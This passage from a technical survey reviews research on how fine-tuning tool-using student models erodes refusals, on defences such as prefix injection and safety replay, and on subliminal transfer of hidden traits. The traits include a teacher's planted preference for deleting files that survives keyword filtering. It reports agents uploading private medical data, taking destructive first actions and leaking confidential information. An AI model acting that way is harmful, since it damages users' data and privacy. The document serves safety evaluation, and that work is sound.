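Running the tools during training is difficult because the student makes many wrong calls. Wrong calls to a calculator are harmless, but a tool that sends email or issues refunds needs a simulated copy. STAR and SeTPO avoid running tools by comparing each call with a reference, which limits them to requests whose correct calls are known in advance. The student can learn to write better calls this way, but because no tool replies to them, it never practises recovering from an error message it caused. That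 practice was the main reason for training on its own attempts.

Generating the attempts also takes computation. Gao and colleagues' students generated roughly 215,000 attempts from 3,920 requests. Generating more attempts at the same request helps less and less, since most of the extra text repeats nearly identical openings, as *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. On-policy distillation can still take much less computation than RL because the teacher gives feedback on every token. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Qwen3's developers put its computing time at about a tenth of RL's.

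## Checking that the student is still cautious

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a fraud. Fine-tuning can erode this ability, just as it can erode arithmetic, even when no training example is harmful. BFCL's irrelevance prompts don't test whether the student still refuses harmful requests, because such requests often fit an available tool, as when a user asks a student with a `send_email` tool to send a threat.

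Losing this ability matters more in a model that acts than in one that only writes. A harmful answer in a chat does damage only if a person acts on it, whereas a program carries out a harmful tool call at once, often before anyone has read it. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025), for example, a web agent uploaded a file of private medical information even though the website warned users not to share such data. Caution also includes asking before an irreversible step. After training, Kovalenko and Redchych's students did this less often in an unfamiliar shop.

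### Harmless chat data can weaken refusals

In early work on ordinary chat data, Qi and colleagues (2023) reported that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) summarises their finding that a small set of openly harmful examples can undo safety training, and that entirely harmless data can erode it to a lesser degree.

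In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, while school arithmetic and medical exam questions mostly did not. However, arithmetic raised one 13-billion-parameter model's compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points.

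Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples and 200 updates. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 updates. Like the general forgetting that Kalajdzievski measured, this damage builds up fastest at the start of training, so keeping the run short doesn't prevent it.

The team also tested whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a linear classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token before the answer, the distance between the two shrank to a median of 38% of the original in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models had kept the information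 that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on how they began their answers. This is closer to an ability the prompt no longer activates than to one that training has overwritten.

### Harmless agent data

Hahm and colleagues tested agents directly. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmless examples of web navigation, and separately on harmless examples of solving tasks with code. They then gave the models ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or deleting critical system files. The table gives percentages before and after training.

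| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |

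All three models completed more harmful tasks after training, for two reasons. They all refused less often on the code tasks, but only Llama did on the web tasks. GLM and Qwen had hardly ever refused harmful web tasks before training, but they had mostly failed at them, and training made them competent enough to succeed. Tracking only completed harmful tasks doesn't separate these two causes, and tracking only refusals would make Qwen look safer after training.

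Two closed models showed the same pattern on code tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 50.2% of the harmful tasks before training and 77.8% after, while its refusals fell from 19.9% to 3.2%. GPT-4o mini changed less. Its completion rate rose from 30.1% to 42.0%, and its refusal rate fell from 40.1% to 37.0%.

The web figures come from only 63 harmful tasks, so GLM's rise in refusals amounts to one more refused task. The web prompt also included an instruction to try not to reject the user's demands, which probably lowered refusals both before and after training.

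Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, it assigned most of the probability at the start of its reply to words that begin an action. Examples that always open with an action can teach a student to open that way whatever the request, just as data full of tool calls teaches it to call a tool for requests that only resemble those needing one.

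### Changing the first words

If the first words of a reply determine whether the model refuses, a developer can write those words for it. When Hahm and colleagues started every reply from the trained Llama with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening for the model's replies. In each of 20 rounds, a capable model proposes five openings, and a program scores them on a few harmless and harmful tasks. The best openings guide the next round. On average, the winning opening raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in code, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8 points. With PING, the trained Llama refused 79% of harmful web tasks but only 36% of harmful code tasks. Placing optimised text at the end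 of the user's request instead gave a refusal rate of only 14% on the harmful web tasks.

PING needs no further training, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the student without the opening gets the less cautious model. A student that writes JSON calls would also need an opening that its parser can skip, and the team did not test one.

### Human-written and synthetic data

Schaffelder and Gatt found that harmless training data can remove a model's safeguards whether people or a teacher model wrote it. Models trained on human-written answers often complied with harmful requests but did so badly, while those trained on synthetic answers complied in clear, competent prose, which is more useful to someone with bad intentions.

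A larger Llama model judged replies to jailbreak prompts from four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and rated about 39% of them at least 4 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality. The version trained on answers from a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B itself, wrote 36% of these highly rated replies, compared with the 25% expected if all four versions were equally risky. This suggests that even a model's own text can be risky training data.

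### Replaying safety examples

Replay can protect refusals as well as arithmetic, but developers rarely publish the safety data they used. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model generate its own safety-related requests and answers. They filter out duplicates and off-topic requests, use a second model to find unsafe answers, and replace those with safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

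They tested this on four models and five ordinary tasks, including school arithmetic and medical questions. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests and the largest drop in accuracy on any of the five tasks.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, GR-SAP | Largest drop on a main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.9 points |
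| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 10.7% | 1.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 13.7% | 9.3 points |

Three of the models lost little performance. Mistral improved the most in safety but lost 9.3 points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to and 4.2 points on medical questions.

Most of Llama's gain came from the corrected answers. Replaying the model's examples without correcting or filtering them reduced harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Discarding the unsafe answers brought the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with safe ones brought it to 0.6%. So for this model, the method works more by adding new safety training than by rehearsing old behaviour.

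Adding more safety data sometimes made the student less safe. When safety data made up 30% of the mixture instead of 10%, Llama's harmful answers on one jailbreak test rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Training on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, was worse than using no safety data and raised Llama's average rate of harmful answers to 31.6%. The team did not measure wrongful refusals, so a developer would have to check that the student still accepts harmless requests. They also used no tool tasks. For a tool-using student, it would make sense to write the safety examples with tool schemas in the prompt, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

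### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher might also pass on a disposition that its examples don't show. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers give a teacher a preference for cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. The student then often says cats when asked for its favourite animal.

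Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original explanation, which depends on the two models having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Both models start from $\theta_0$, and learning to like cats moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs on the number lists change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference by one step of gradient descent, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

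$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the teacher and student start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to cats, and $\Delta$ no longer describes a meaningful direction in the student's weights.

Most experiments across model families fit this account. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers named them in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base model as its teacher got better at counting letters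 by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

However, shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35 points. When the models differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

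In on-policy distillation, the teacher's animal preference passed to a different student model in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. In a related test that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing the animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Part of the signal was therefore in the probabilities the teacher gave to words that never appeared in the text, so a developer who filters only the text would miss it.

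Transfer through numbers is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and little in Qwen when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Transfer also disappeared with full fine-tuning in their experiments, but Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning.

### A preference for deleting things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) extended the experiment to small tool-using students. They trained a Llama teacher with 8 billion parameters to prefer deleting files and accounts, then had it write short plans for harmless tasks such as listing files. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or used a word such as "remove" or "wipe". They trained the students on the remaining plans, between 64 and 245 of 400 per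 run for the Llama 8B student.

The team then gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules, with both destructive and reversible tools available. The table gives the share of trials in which the first real action was destructive.

| Student | Before training | After training | The three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
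| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

Some of the increase does not come from the teacher's preference. A Llama 8B student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks still chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. Training on short plans seems to teach a student to commit to an action immediately. The team didn't run this control for the Qwen student, so this general effect could explain its entire 9-point gain. In a separate test with shell commands, the Qwen student went from never choosing the teacher's preferred command first to choosing it first 45% of the time, but that test had only 20 tasks.

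The evidence is stronger for the Llama 8B student. In a version where the student could look things up first and the tools really ran, 33.9% of its episodes ended with something destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. Its scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so these general tests would not have revealed the problem. It still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete.

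Dixit's experiment used teachers and a student from different model families, but the student, Llama 3.3, had 70 billion parameters. It was trained on about 1,000 harmless tool-call records. In a simulated office scenario, it leaked confidential information in 4.6% of trials before training, 15.5% after training on records written by Gemini, and 11.0% after training on records written by Claude. Public ToolACE data raised the rate only to 7.3%. When Gemini wrote records with harmful actions and a filter removed those actions, the rate was 24.6%, almost the same as without the filter. The leaking test used a single prompt, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

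The argument from shared starting weights does not apply to a student from another model family, and transfer through unrelated data is usually weak or absent in that case, though the tool-use results don't rule it out. The risk is clearest when the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student's starting model. This is a reason to prefer an unrelated teacher, whereas Koh and colleagues found that a related teacher causes less forgetting. However, models of different sizes in one family don't share starting weights either.

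### What to test

Only some of these results come from students like the ones a developer would distil.

| Study | Student size (parameters) | Tool use in training | Tool use in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Dang and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Dixit | 70 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | 8 to 32 billion | No | No |
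| Schaffelder and Gatt | 8 and 70 billion | No | No |
| Fang, Zhou and Chen | 7 to 8 billion | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Mostly 160 million | No | No |

Direct tests therefore support the claims that refusals erode in small agents and that a planted preference transfers, though these tests used web actions, code and short plans more than JSON calls. The benefit of replaying safety examples and the comparison of human-written with synthetic data are extrapolations. None of the studies measured refusals in a tool-using student with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

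Before and after training, a developer can test the student in a simulated copy of the application with harmful requests that its tools could carry out. Each should be paired with a similar harmless request, as in Hahm and colleagues' web benchmark, which pairs buying an illegal item with buying a legal one. Counting completions and refusals on both sets shows whether the student has become less cautious, more capable, or more likely to refuse even harmless requests. A third set should contain ambiguous tasks where a reversible action would be enough, because Dang and colleagues' students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but went wrong on such tasks.

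Searching for phrases such as "I can't" is a poor way to count refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) notes that this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style. Using a judge model from a different family, and having a person read a sample, is safer. Refusal rates alone are not enough, because a model that refuses most requests can still do serious harm on the few it accepts, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out.

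A safe result from one training run is also weak evidence that another run will be safe. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, compliance rates varied by up to 26 points across three runs that differed only in the random seed, and Dang and colleagues' Llama 8B students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Developers therefore have to test the exact model they will deploy, and test it again after any further training.
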